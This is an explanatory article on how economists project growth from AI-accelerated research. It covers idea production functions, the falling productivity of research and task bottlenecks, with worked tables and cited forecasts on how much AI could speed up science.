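# Economic growth from AI-accelerated research: how projections of output, health and leisure are built and tested

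## The claim and the growth model behind it

Economic growth is the yearly rise in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of goods and services in an economy. Over the long run, most of the rise in GDP per person in rich countries comes from new ideas, such as better machines, medicines, crops and ways of organising work. People find those ideas through research, so artificial intelligence (AI) that could do research itself might change the pace of growth. Economists have built a family of models around this possibility. In the boldest versions, AI takes over much of the research, output multiplies within a few decades, many diseases become less common and people can work much less.

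### What the forecasters claim

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the scenario its best-known form in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guessed that such a system could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, and called the result the "compressed 21st century". He was more careful about the economy, describing growth of 20 percent a year in developing countries as a "dream scenario", with half coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology.

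In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he spoke of growth of 10 to 20 percent a year for the economy in general. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a short news brief, he has also put the figure at 10 to 15 percent. The shift to the economy in general matters more than the change in the figure, because a poor country can grow fast by adopting what richer countries already use. Several East Asian economies managed about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century. A country at the technological frontier has nobody to copy, so growth that fast would need another source.

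OODA Loop also quotes another insider, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who went further and wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the decade ahead. The most extreme scenario for the US economy in *What will our economic future look like?* (September 2026), by Anthropic's economists, has GDP growing by 15 percent a year, and the company does not say how likely it is. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add a total of less than 2 percent to US GDP over ten years, as Potlogea and Ho (2025) point out in *AI and explosive growth redux*.

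The baseline for these numbers is growth in US income per person, which has averaged about 2 percent a year for 150 years, roughly a twentyfold rise. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, goes through the technologies that arrived in that time, including electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. None of them shifted the long-run rate, and neither did the increase in computing power, although a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

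That record supports two different conclusions. Charles Jones (2026), in his lecture slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, allows that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI might be the next one and keep growth at 2 percent a while longer. He also takes seriously the case for a real acceleration. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, add that steady growth is a recent anomaly, because the world's growth rate clearly rose with the Industrial Revolution. A 150-year record from one growth regime is therefore rather weak evidence about whether a regime can end.

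### Growth arithmetic

An economy that grows at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For small rates, dividing 70 by the growth rate in percent gives nearly the same answer.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Multiple after 10 years | Multiple after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 7% | 10 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 | 17 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 66 |
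| 30% | 2.6 | 14 | 2,620 |

Small differences in the growth rate become large differences in income over a generation. The columnist Tim Harford (2025) observes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that at 7 percent a year, people who have children at 30 could expect those children to grow up about eight times richer than they were. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas use the same arithmetic against the optimists. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that, by their calculation, "10 times richer in 15 years" means growth of 16.6 percent a year, which would make the world 100 times richer in 30 years. Anyone who finds the second figure absurd should be uneasy about the first, though this doesn't refute the forecast.

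Three mistakes are common here. Anthropic gives a doubling time of 4.5 years for its 15 percent scenario, but yearly compounding gives 5.0 years and continuous compounding gives 4.6. Forecasts also tend to be for total GDP, while the historical 2 percent rate is for income per person, so a fair comparison requires removing population growth first. And "explosive growth" has two meanings. Strictly, it means growth whose rate keeps rising, but Potlogea and Ho use it for any rate above 30 percent a year. Steady growth of 15 percent a year would be unprecedented for countries at the technological frontier, but not explosive in either sense.

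### A higher level or a higher rate

AI could raise output once, or it could raise the growth rate permanently. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek separated these effects in a 2023 projection, which Cunningham (2025) summarises in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. If AI makes people who work with information 30 percent more productive, and such work makes up 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 0.30 × 0.60 = 18 percent. This is a level effect, because output stays higher but growth returns to its old rate once everyone has the tools. Their growth effect adds a percentage point to annual growth, because the same tools also speed up innovation.

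With baseline productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year, output per worker after 20 years is 1.35 times its starting value without AI, 1.59 times with the one-off 18 percent level effect, and 1.93 times with both that effect and one extra percentage point of annual growth. The extra point takes about 17 years to raise output as much as the level effect does, and its contribution keeps growing after that.

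A one-time gain and a permanent increase in growth look alike at first. An 18 percent gain spread over ten years adds about 1.7 points a year while it lasts, which is more than the permanent effect adds. The usual error is to extend the growth rate from the adoption years for decades. A forecast has probably made this mistake if it includes no source of further gains after the last firm has adopted the technology. Software, for example, accounts for about 2 percent of US spending, as Conversable Economist notes, and cutting its price to zero would give the economy a one-time boost.

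### Why ideas drive long-run growth

A permanent rise in the growth rate needs something that doesn't run out, and the standard candidate is ideas. The economist Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for explaining why ideas are special. Jones (2024) compares ideas with computers in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. One computer makes one worker more productive, so a thousand workers need a thousand computers, but one new idea can make any number of people more productive at once.

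If a country of bakers doubles its bakers and ovens, it makes twice the bread, and each person has the same amount as before. If it only adds ovens, each extra oven per baker adds less bread than the last, until another adds almost none. But if one baker discovers a better yeast, every baker can use the discovery immediately without leaving less of it for the others. Bread per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, however many people share it. Economists track the effect of that stock through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

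Trammell and Korinek identify an important exception. If machines could run themselves and build more machines, a shortage of workers would no longer limit output, and adding machines could drive fast growth without any new ideas. They find that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating research alone might not. A projection based only on automated research therefore relies on the less certain route, though that route doesn't have to wait for robots.

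### The idea production function

Where do the ideas come from? Growth economists answer with one equation, the idea production function:

new ideas per year = ν × R^λ × A^φ

- A is the stock of ideas already found, in units chosen so that 1 percent more ideas means 1 percent higher TFP.
- R is research input: the people, equipment, compute and money that go into finding new ideas.
- ν (nu) is a constant that sets the scale.
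- λ (lambda) shows how well extra research effort pays off within a given year. At λ = 1, twice the effort finds twice the ideas. At λ = 0.75 it finds only 1.68 times as many, because some teams duplicate each other's work.
- φ (phi) shows how past discoveries affect the next one. A positive φ means that old ideas help, as the microscope helped biology. A negative φ means that researchers have already picked the easy ones.

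Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, g = ν × R^λ × A^(φ−1). If φ = 1, constant research effort produces constant growth forever. If φ is below 1, a growing stock of ideas lowers the growth rate, and growth lasts only as long as research input keeps rising. Economists call this case semi-endogenous growth, and the evidence favours it. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that US research productivity halves every 13 years. The exact values of λ and φ remain in dispute.

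Growth holds steady in that case only when the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the drag from A, which happens when g = λ/(1−φ) × the growth rate of research input. The fraction λ/(1−φ) is the long-run return to research, meaning the percentage by which the stock of ideas eventually rises after a permanent 1 percent increase in research input.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ = 1 and φ = −1, so the return is 0.5. If research input grows by 4 percent a year, ideas grow by 2 percent. Now suppose AI doubles research input overnight, and input then keeps growing at 4 percent a year. Idea growth jumps to 4 percent, then slows as the easier discoveries are used up, to about 2.5 percent after 25 years and eventually back to 2 percent. The stock of ideas ends up 41 percent higher than it would have been (2^0.5 = 1.41), but its long-run growth rate is unchanged, so in this model even doubling all research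 has only a level effect.

*The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) concludes that long-run growth in living standards depends on growth in the worldwide number of people searching for ideas. Populations can't grow quickly forever, but the number of computers might keep growing quickly for quite a while. AI could therefore keep R rising when the supply of people no longer does, which is the basis for expecting it to change the growth rate.

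### Tasks, automation and bottlenecks

How much AI adds to R depends on the work researchers do, which the models break into tasks. A task is one step in producing a good or an idea. Anthropic's example is a nurse, who checks on patients, draws blood, charts vital signs and orders supplies. If AI drafts discharge instructions for her to correct, it augments her work. If it charts the vital signs without her, it automates that task. Other tasks, such as bathing a patient, stay with her.

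Automation pays off gradually. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models firms that hand a task to a machine once the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. If a nurse and a machine can each make a chart entry for $3, switching to the machine saves nothing that day. The savings come later because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in their US data. At 3 points a year, other things equal, the machine's entry would cost about 55 percent as much as the nurse's after 20 years.

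What does cheap charting do for the ward as a whole? That depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily plenty of one task makes up for scarcity of another. Suppose care consists of charting and bedside work in equal parts, one unit of each. The standard formula is

care = (½ × charting^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × bedside^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

and the table gives the amount of care, starting from 1, when charting multiplies and bedside work stays put.

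| Elasticity of substitution | Care with 10 times the charting | Care with 1,000 times the charting |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| σ = 1 (the limiting case) | 3.2 | 32 |
| σ = 2 | 4.3 | 266 |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 500 |

When σ is below 1, every task is essential. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited charting can at most double the care, because patients still need someone at the bedside. Bedside work is the bottleneck, or what Charles Jones calls a weak link, an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total care. If the nurse spends the hours freed from charting at the bedside, the limit rises to four times the original care.

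Research has bottlenecks too. Amodei compares the problem to hiring more pilots for an air force that has run out of planes. Cells take time to grow and many experiments have to be done in sequence, so he expects AI to speed up biology about tenfold and doubts that a hundredfold speedup is possible.

### The chain of assumptions

A projection has to pass through five assumptions in order, and a generous choice at any one of them carries through to the end.

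1. How fast research gets harder. This sets the long-run return. At 0.5, doubling research input eventually yields 41 percent more ideas; at 0.25 it yields 19 percent.
2. How much of research AI can do. With σ at 0.5, AI would have to make tasks worth about 29 percent of research costs practically free to double research input, assuming that researchers move to the remaining tasks.
3. Whether the gains feed back. Some of the new ideas will be better chips and better AI, which raise research input again. If each round adds less than the one before, the process settles down. If each adds more, growth keeps accelerating until a bottleneck stops it.
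4. How the gains reach the wider economy. If the fields that speed up account for a fifth of spending, 41 percent more ideas in those fields adds only about 7 percent to output. Adoption matters here as well. Moll, in Nolan's account, lists five things that must all go right for an AI growth explosion, and only one of them, AI that improves itself through automated research, is about research. The others are automation spreading faster than it ever has, people continuing to spend on whatever AI makes cheap, enough demand to absorb the output, and no major AI-related cyber incident that wrecks trust and investment.
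5. How the gains become health and leisure. GDP counts neither an extra year of life nor a free Friday. To include them, a forecaster has to decide how much consumption people would give up for another life-year, and how much of a higher income they would rather take as time off.

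## Setting how fast research gets harder

A forecaster's first choice is the long-run return to research, λ/(1−φ), and most economy-wide estimates of it go back to a single paper.

### Measuring research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their research productivity, so dividing the growth rate by the effective number of researchers gives research productivity. The paper calculates that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. A laboratory that spends $20 million when such a worker earns $200,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if half the money went on equipment.

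For computer chips, the growth rate comes from Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years. This pace held for decades, but maintaining it came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For crops, the team compared growth in yields with spending on seed research. Corn yields rose at a fairly steady pace between 1969 and 2009, while the research behind them grew more than 23-fold by the narrowest measure.

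Research productivity is harder to measure in medicine, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses several measures. New drugs approved per researcher fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2014. The paper also estimates the years of life saved as death rates from cancer and heart disease fell, and compares them with the number of clinical trials or publications on each disease. For cancer as a whole, research productivity fell several-fold measured by trials but hardly at all measured by publications.

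The estimate for the whole US economy uses growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold while TFP growth has fallen, so research productivity, or TFP growth per unit of research effort, has fallen 41-fold, a halving every 13 years.

The economy-wide figure alone doesn't show that research is getting harder. A growing economy makes more kinds of product, and if researchers spread out across them, total research could rise while research on each product stayed constant and just as productive. The chip and corn cases are stronger evidence because research on a single product multiplied and that product didn't improve any faster.

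### From falling productivity to a return

If λ = 1, research productivity in the idea production function is proportional to A^(φ−1), so each 1 percent rise in the stock of ideas, A, lowers research productivity by (1−φ) percent. Bloom and colleagues estimate 1−φ at 3.1 for the US economy, so φ is −2.1 and the long-run return is 1/3.1, or 0.32.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the working paper behind Anthropic's scenarios, converts the same 3.1 to 2.86, which gives a return of 0.35. Charles Jones co-wrote both papers, and the two figures are the same estimate in different units. The 2026 paper measures ideas by their effect on labour's productivity, so it multiplies 3.1 by labour's 60 percent share of income to get 1.86. It also counts research input in goods. Wages rise as ideas accumulate, so the same quantity of goods hires fewer researchers,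 which adds 1 to the figure.

| Unit for ideas | Unit for research input | Long-run return |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | Researchers | 0.32 |
| Labour's productivity | Goods | 0.35 |
| TFP | Goods | 0.21 |

The gap between 0.32 and 0.21 is large enough to matter. A research budget ten times larger in goods would eventually pay for only about 4.5 times as many researchers, because the new ideas would have more than doubled wages. If AI does the research and the price of its computers doesn't follow wages, the researcher-based figure is probably the better one to use.

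### Disputes about the estimate

In a 2020 follow-up, Böing and Hünermund applied the method to firms in China and Germany and found that research productivity was falling there as well as in the United States. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, cites their study and notes that the method rests on an optimistic view of progress, since it takes as given that chips and crops are still improving as usual and measures only how much research effort the improvement takes.

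Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short blog post, objects to the word "harder". Chips had doubled in density 25 times since the early 1970s, which made them over 30 million times as dense. The writer doesn't find it odd that the next doubling needs many more researchers, because it adds vastly more transistors than the first did.

The objection to the word "harder" is fair, but it doesn't change the estimated return. With λ = 1, the number of new ideas per researcher is proportional to A^φ, so it falls as A rises only if φ is below zero, but the growth each researcher contributes falls whenever φ is below one. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent, which implies a return of about 5 and a φ of 0.8. Each chip researcher was therefore adding more transistors but contributing less growth. Projections need the growth measure because living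 standards compound. Forecasters can't use the chip figure of 5 for the whole economy, because doubling chip density doesn't double TFP.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists other grounds for doubt. Some critics argue that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, and others that the measurement is flawed. A third group argues that new technology has become less disruptive while research remains just as efficient. Other researchers have criticised these explanations.

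The effect of mismeasured TFP growth on the return is easy to calculate. On a steady path, the return equals the growth rate of ideas divided by the growth rate of research input, and the 0.32 figure corresponds to TFP growth of 1 percent and research growth of 3.1 percent. If official statistics miss enough improvements that TFP actually grew by 1.5 percent, the return is 0.48. If half of measured TFP growth came from something other than research, such as a better match of people to jobs, the return is 0.16. For the return to be 1, official statistics would have to have missed two-thirds of TFP growth for decades.

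### A tenfold rise in research

Suppose AI multiplies research input by ten overnight, and input then stays at ten times its old path. With a return of 0.35 (1/2.86), λ = 1 and baseline idea growth of 1 percent a year, research input on the old path rises by 2.86 percent a year, the rate needed to keep ideas growing at 1 percent.

On the first day the stock of ideas is the same as before and ten times as much research is going on, so idea growth jumps to 10 percent. Then the easier discoveries start to run out ahead of schedule. Let u be the number of times harder it has become to raise ideas by 1 percent, compared with the old path. Idea growth is then 10/u percent. Since u rises by 2.86 percent for each percent that ideas pull ahead of the old path, it follows

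u = 10 − 9e^(−0.0286t)

where t is years since the jump, and the ratio of ideas to their old path is u^0.35.

| Years after the jump | Idea growth per year | Ideas relative to the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.7 |
| 30 | 1.6% | 1.9 |
| 50 | 1.3% | 2.1 |
| Long run | 1% | 2.2 |

In the long run, each percentage point of growth takes ten times as much research, so the tenfold jump raises the level but not the long-run growth rate, as with the doubling worked out earlier. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) also separates the factors that set the level from those that set long-run growth, in a model where new knowledge comes from old knowledge, research spending and research labour.

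The example can also be compared with Amodei's "compressed 21st century", although he was writing about biology and these figures describe the whole economy. In the first ten years, the tenfold jump produces about 51 years of progress at the old pace, which is within his range of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. But the next decade produces only 25 years of progress, and the one after that 18. Fitting a century of progress into the first decade would take about 50 times the original research input.

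The size of the initial jump in idea growth depends on λ. If λ is 0.5 and φ is −0.43, the return is still 0.35 and ideas still end up at 2.2 times their old path. But idea growth starts at 3.2 percent instead of 10 percent, and after ten years ideas are only 1.2 times their old path. Long-run trends give a much better estimate of the return than of λ and φ separately, so the early years of a projection are less certain than the level it eventually reaches.

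### What changes when φ is near zero or one

The next table repeats the tenfold jump with λ = 1 and the same 1 percent baseline.

| φ | Long-run return | Idea growth after 10 years | Ideas relative to the old path after 10 years | After 30 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.86 | 0.35 | 3.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 5.4% | 1.9 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2% | 2.4 | 11 | 10 billion |
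| 1 | No limit | 10% | 2.5 | 15 | No limit |

The results range from 1.5 to 2.5 after ten years and diverge widely after that. A bad guess about φ makes a fifty-year forecast unreliable, though a ten-year forecast can still be usable.

Paul Romer's 1990 model of growth sets φ = 1, which matches 150 years of steady growth. But US research effort rose 23-fold while TFP growth didn't rise at all. With φ = 1, TFP growth should have risen 23-fold if λ is 1, and almost fivefold even if λ is 0.5.

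A φ near zero has somewhat better support. Bloom and colleagues also studied individual firms, using sales growth as one measure of new ideas, and those data imply that 1−φ is only a little above 1. But sales can grow for reasons unrelated to new ideas, so this is weaker evidence than TFP for projecting the whole economy. For such projections, a return of about 0.3 is the best-supported choice, and 0.2 and 0.5 are sensible alternatives to test. AI research has its own return, which affects whether AI progress can speed up further AI progress.

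### Mistaking the burst for a new growth rate

Forecasters can mistake this early burst for a permanent rate, as they can with gains from adoption. In the tenfold example, the model projects that ideas will multiply by 2.6 over 30 years. Idea growth averages 5.1 percent a year over the first decade, and extending that average to 30 years would multiply ideas by 4.6. Extending the first day's 10 percent annual rate would multiply them by 20.

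One sign of the error is that a forecast multiplies the growth rate by the same number as research input without stating when the new rate applies. Another is that it doesn't state how research input changes after the jump. Holding idea growth at 10 percent would require research input to keep growing by about 29 percent a year, doubling roughly every two and a half years.

### Why slower population growth raises the stakes

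Rich countries have kept ideas growing by putting ever more effort into research, and population growth now supplies little of the increase. In Korinek and colleagues' baseline, research effort has to grow by 3.1 percent a year to keep TFP growing at 1 percent. Growth in the US labour force provides only 0.3 points of that. The other 2.8 points come from raising research's share of GDP every year, from 3.5 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030. At that pace the share would reach 14 percent in the 2070s and all of GDP in about 120 years, so it has to stop rising eventually.

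With a return of 0.32 and only the labour force still growing, TFP growth would eventually fall to about 0.1 percent a year. If the number of researchers stopped growing, TFP growth would fall from 1 percent to 0.24 percent after a century. If the number of researchers shrank by 0.5 percent a year, as it might with small families, the stock of ideas would never double.

This makes AI more important, because without it incomes may stagnate instead of growing at a steady 2 percent a year. To sustain growth, AI has to keep adding to research input every year. If the number of researchers shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, a one-time tenfold jump in research input raises the ceiling on ideas from 1.9 times today's stock to 3.8 times, but growth still fades to zero.

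In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model the production of goods with a fixed workforce. Each year, machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do, and output can still grow at a steady rate. If machines took over research tasks in the same way, research input could keep rising with no more scientists than today.

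## Estimating how much AI can speed up a field of research

The tenfold rise in research input in the last section was an assumption. To estimate the rise instead, a forecaster has to work out which parts of research AI can do and how much the remaining parts slow research down. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a method for this that can be applied to anything from one laboratory to a whole field. He and Charles Jones both co-wrote Aghion, Jones and Jones.

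### Three numbers for a field

The model describes a research team with a fixed budget that wants to improve some outcome as fast as possible. The outcome can be as narrow as finding the shape of one protein or as broad as raising life expectancy. The work consists of many tasks. For example, a team developing a cancer drug has to find the mutation behind a tumour, learn what the mutated protein does, look for a compound that blocks it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people.

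People can do every task in the model, and machines take over the ones they can do more cheaply. "Machines" covers microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. Three numbers then determine how much better machines speed up the field:

- the share of research tasks that machines do
- how good machines are at those tasks for their cost, compared with people
- the strength of the bottlenecks, meaning the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ

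Benjamin Jones measures bottlenecks with a parameter θ, where σ = 1/(1−θ). In his main case, θ = −1, so σ = 0.5, the value used earlier for the nurse's ward.

### Why spending shows what an improvement is worth

Researchers can use a field's spending on a task to estimate how important the task is, which they cannot observe directly. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year on machines and $2 million on people. If its machines become 1 percent more productive, it can do its present work for about $10,000 less, which is a third of 1 percent of its budget, and use the savings to do a third of 1 percent more of everything. The gain from a small improvement therefore equals the improvement multiplied by the share of spending it applies to.

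A large improvement earns less than this rule suggests. When σ is below one, a laboratory with very cheap machine work is short of human work, so it moves money from machines to people. The machines' share of spending falls, and each further improvement applies to a smaller part of the budget. If s is the machines' original share of spending and m is how many times more productive they become, then

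speed-up = (s × m^(σ−1) + 1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table uses σ = 0.5 and machines at one third of spending.

| Machines become | Research speeds up by a factor of | Machines' share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as good | 1.23 | 26% |
| 10 times as good | 1.68 | 14% |
| 100 times as good | 2.04 | 5% |
| Infinitely good | 2.25 | 0% |

The last row is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. Even perfect machines would little more than double the pace of research if they did only the tasks that machines do today, because people would still have to do the rest.

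In 2024 Amodei proposed discussing the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and which other factors limit the gains. The table shows one way to calculate these returns. Making today's machines ten times as good adds 68 percent to the pace of research, and making them infinitely good adds only another 34 percent.

### Is one third the right share?

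Benjamin Jones takes the one-third figure from US and OECD statistics, in which labour makes up about two thirds of research spending. But the other third includes buildings, electricity, materials, and instruments that no AI can replace. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, it improves a sixth of spending, and infinitely good AI speeds up research by a factor of (5/6)^(−2) = 1.44.

A shorter calculation gives both results. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling on the speed-up is 1 divided by the square of the share of today's spending that goes on tasks AI won't do. That ceiling is 2.25 if the share is two thirds and 1.44 if it is five sixths.

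In some fields the share is much smaller than a third. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) reports that equipment and software take only about 4 percent of research spending at US universities. In 2020 the figure was 14 percent in chemistry and 15 percent in physics and materials science. Perfecting all the equipment and software would speed up research by a factor of 1.09 at a 4 percent share and 1.38 at 15 percent. These spending shares leave out buildings and materials, so they don't contradict the one-third figure, but they suggest that one third is a high estimate of the share AI could improve.

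The share can also rise. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that research built on deep learning, the method behind modern AI, uses capital about five times as intensively as US science and engineering research does now. They calculate that productivity growth could nearly double if such methods spread widely. But their main calculation in effect sets σ to 1, so better machines can speed up research without limit. At σ = 1 and a one-third share, machines 100 times as good would make research 4.6 times as fast, compared with 2.04 times in the table.

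### When AI takes over people's tasks

The estimates so far assume that people keep all their present tasks. Suppose machines already do half of all research tasks and account for a third of the spending. At σ = 0.5, this implies that a machine costs a quarter as much per task as a person. If machines took over every remaining task at the same relative cost, research would speed up by a factor of 2.25. If machines were only slightly cheaper than people, full automation would gain almost nothing, as with the nurse and the $3 chart entry.

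The big gains come when machines both improve and take over more tasks. Let ρ (rho) be the fraction of their present tasks that people keep. People now account for two thirds of spending, so with infinitely good machines the gain is at most (2ρ/3)^(−2). The table also shows the gains from less capable machines, assuming they start with half the tasks.

| Present tasks people keep | Machines as good as now | 10 times as good | 100 times as good | Infinitely good |
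|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 8.1 | 20 | 36 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| None | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds progress up tenfold, because the Industrial Revolution raised growth by 10 to 20 times. If people keep half their tasks, even infinitely good machines speed progress up only ninefold, so a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least about 53 percent of the tasks. The more tasks AI takes over beyond that, the less good it has to be at them. To reach tenfold, it needs to be about 100 times as good as today's machines if it takes over 60 percent of people's tasks, but only about 10 times as good if it takes over 80 percent.

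He applies this to Amodei's picture of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If more than half of researchers' tasks need something other than a computer, millions of geniuses won't deliver a tenfold speed-up at σ = 0.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction within AI research, modelling how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing separately from how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Forecasters often confuse the two, although a fall in the price of AI is little evidence that it can do new tasks.

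All these speed-ups are initial jumps in research input, so they enter the idea production function as the tenfold jump did. With a long-run return of 0.35, a factor of 2.25 eventually leaves the stock of ideas 33 percent higher than it would have been, and a factor of 225 leaves it 6.7 times as high. The model also assumes λ = 1. With λ = 0.75, the smaller speed-up initially raises idea growth to 1.8 times its old rate instead of 2.25 times.

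Speed-ups far smaller than tenfold could still matter a great deal. If growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, people would be about 47 times as rich after 150 years, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. As with the tenfold jump, a single burst would not sustain the higher growth, so AI would have to keep taking over tasks or keep improving.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The results are very sensitive to σ. The next table keeps machines at one third of spending and makes them infinitely good.

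| σ | Speed-up if people keep all their tasks | Share of people's tasks AI must take over for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 85% |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 53% |
| 0.67 | 3.4 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 5% |
| 1 | No limit | None |

The main evidence for 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of how the citations a research team gets depend on its members' citation records. In all of the hundreds of fields they studied, the weaker members mattered more than a simple average would imply, and in the typical field the team's result was close to the harmonic average of its members' records. If one scientist's work usually gets 10 citations and another's gets 40, the simple average is 25 but the harmonic average is 16. A harmonic average corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

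Benjamin Jones acknowledges that the study varied people rather than machines, but holds that the same principles apply. The estimate may still not carry over to machines. Scientists choose their co-authors, and a strong scientist may save the best projects for strong partners, which would make weak partners seem to hurt a paper more than they do. Differences between scientists are also small compared with a thousandfold improvement in a machine. And a laboratory with very cheap computing can redesign its work around it, for example by replacing some experiments with simulations, while a team writing one paper has little time to reorganise. Such redesign would make σ higher in the long run than the team data suggest.

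He also offers some checks from experience. A computer can run a regression on a million observations in seconds, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics doesn't seem to have become ten times faster at understanding the economy. Microscopes and telescopes improved on human eyesight almost without limit, yet many diseases and much of the universe remain poorly understood. These examples make a very high σ unlikely, but they don't determine its value. If calculation was 5 percent of the cost of economics and became a billion times cheaper, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.8 at σ = 1 and 1.1 at σ = 0.5. Without a measure of progress in economics, it's hard to tell which of these happened.

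The most direct test of whether researchers and computing can replace each other uses data from AI companies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time, and they measured how far the companies shifted towards using more computing per employee. They estimated a σ of 2.58, which would mean that extra researchers can easily replace computing.

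But AI models also grew, so testing an idea on a model near the frontier took far more computing. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of frontier-sized experiments instead of total computing, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The data aren't sufficient to determine which version is right. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research computing was a third of its training computing in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate.

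*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls these findings inconclusive and suggests better tests. Companies could give teams random amounts of labour and computing, which would be expensive, or replace some human labour with AI. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both doubled.

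The survey asks about too small a change to estimate σ well. If researchers and computing matter equally to begin with, doubling only the researchers would multiply progress by 1.33 at σ = 0.5, 1.41 at σ = 1 and 1.46 at σ = 2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. Asking about ten times as many researchers would work better, because the answers would range from 1.8 to 4.3, as far apart as in the nurse example.

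For now, σ = 0.5 is a reasonable starting value for research in general, because the team study covers many fields and experience with earlier research tools broadly agrees with it. A forecaster should also show results for 0.25 and 0.67, because the share of people's tasks that AI must take over for a tenfold speed-up falls from 73 percent at 0.25 to 30 percent at 0.67.

### Thinking fields and experimental fields

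AI can speed up research in some fields much more than in others. In pure mathematics and software design, nearly all the work is thinking or happens on a computer, so very capable AI could make research many times faster. Drug development and particle physics depend on experiments, which can limit the speedup. In the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), the transcript of a talk, Benjamin Jones expects the biggest gains in work that people already do entirely on computers, because AI doesn't have to wait for people to do lab work.

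Under the rule about untouched spending, the ceiling on the speedup can differ widely between fields. Suppose, for illustration, that AI eventually does tasks worth 90 percent of spending in mathematics, 40 percent in drug research and 30 percent in particle physics, where accelerators and detectors are expensive. With infinitely good AI and σ = 0.5, the ceilings are 100 for mathematics, 2.8 for drug research and 2.0 for particle physics.

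The figure for mathematics is also the least certain. If people were essential for tasks worth 30 percent of spending, such as choosing worthwhile questions and checking that the answers mean what they seem to, the ceiling would fall from 100 to 11. When AI can do most of a field's work, a forecast depends mainly on the few tasks that still need people, which are the hardest to list in advance.

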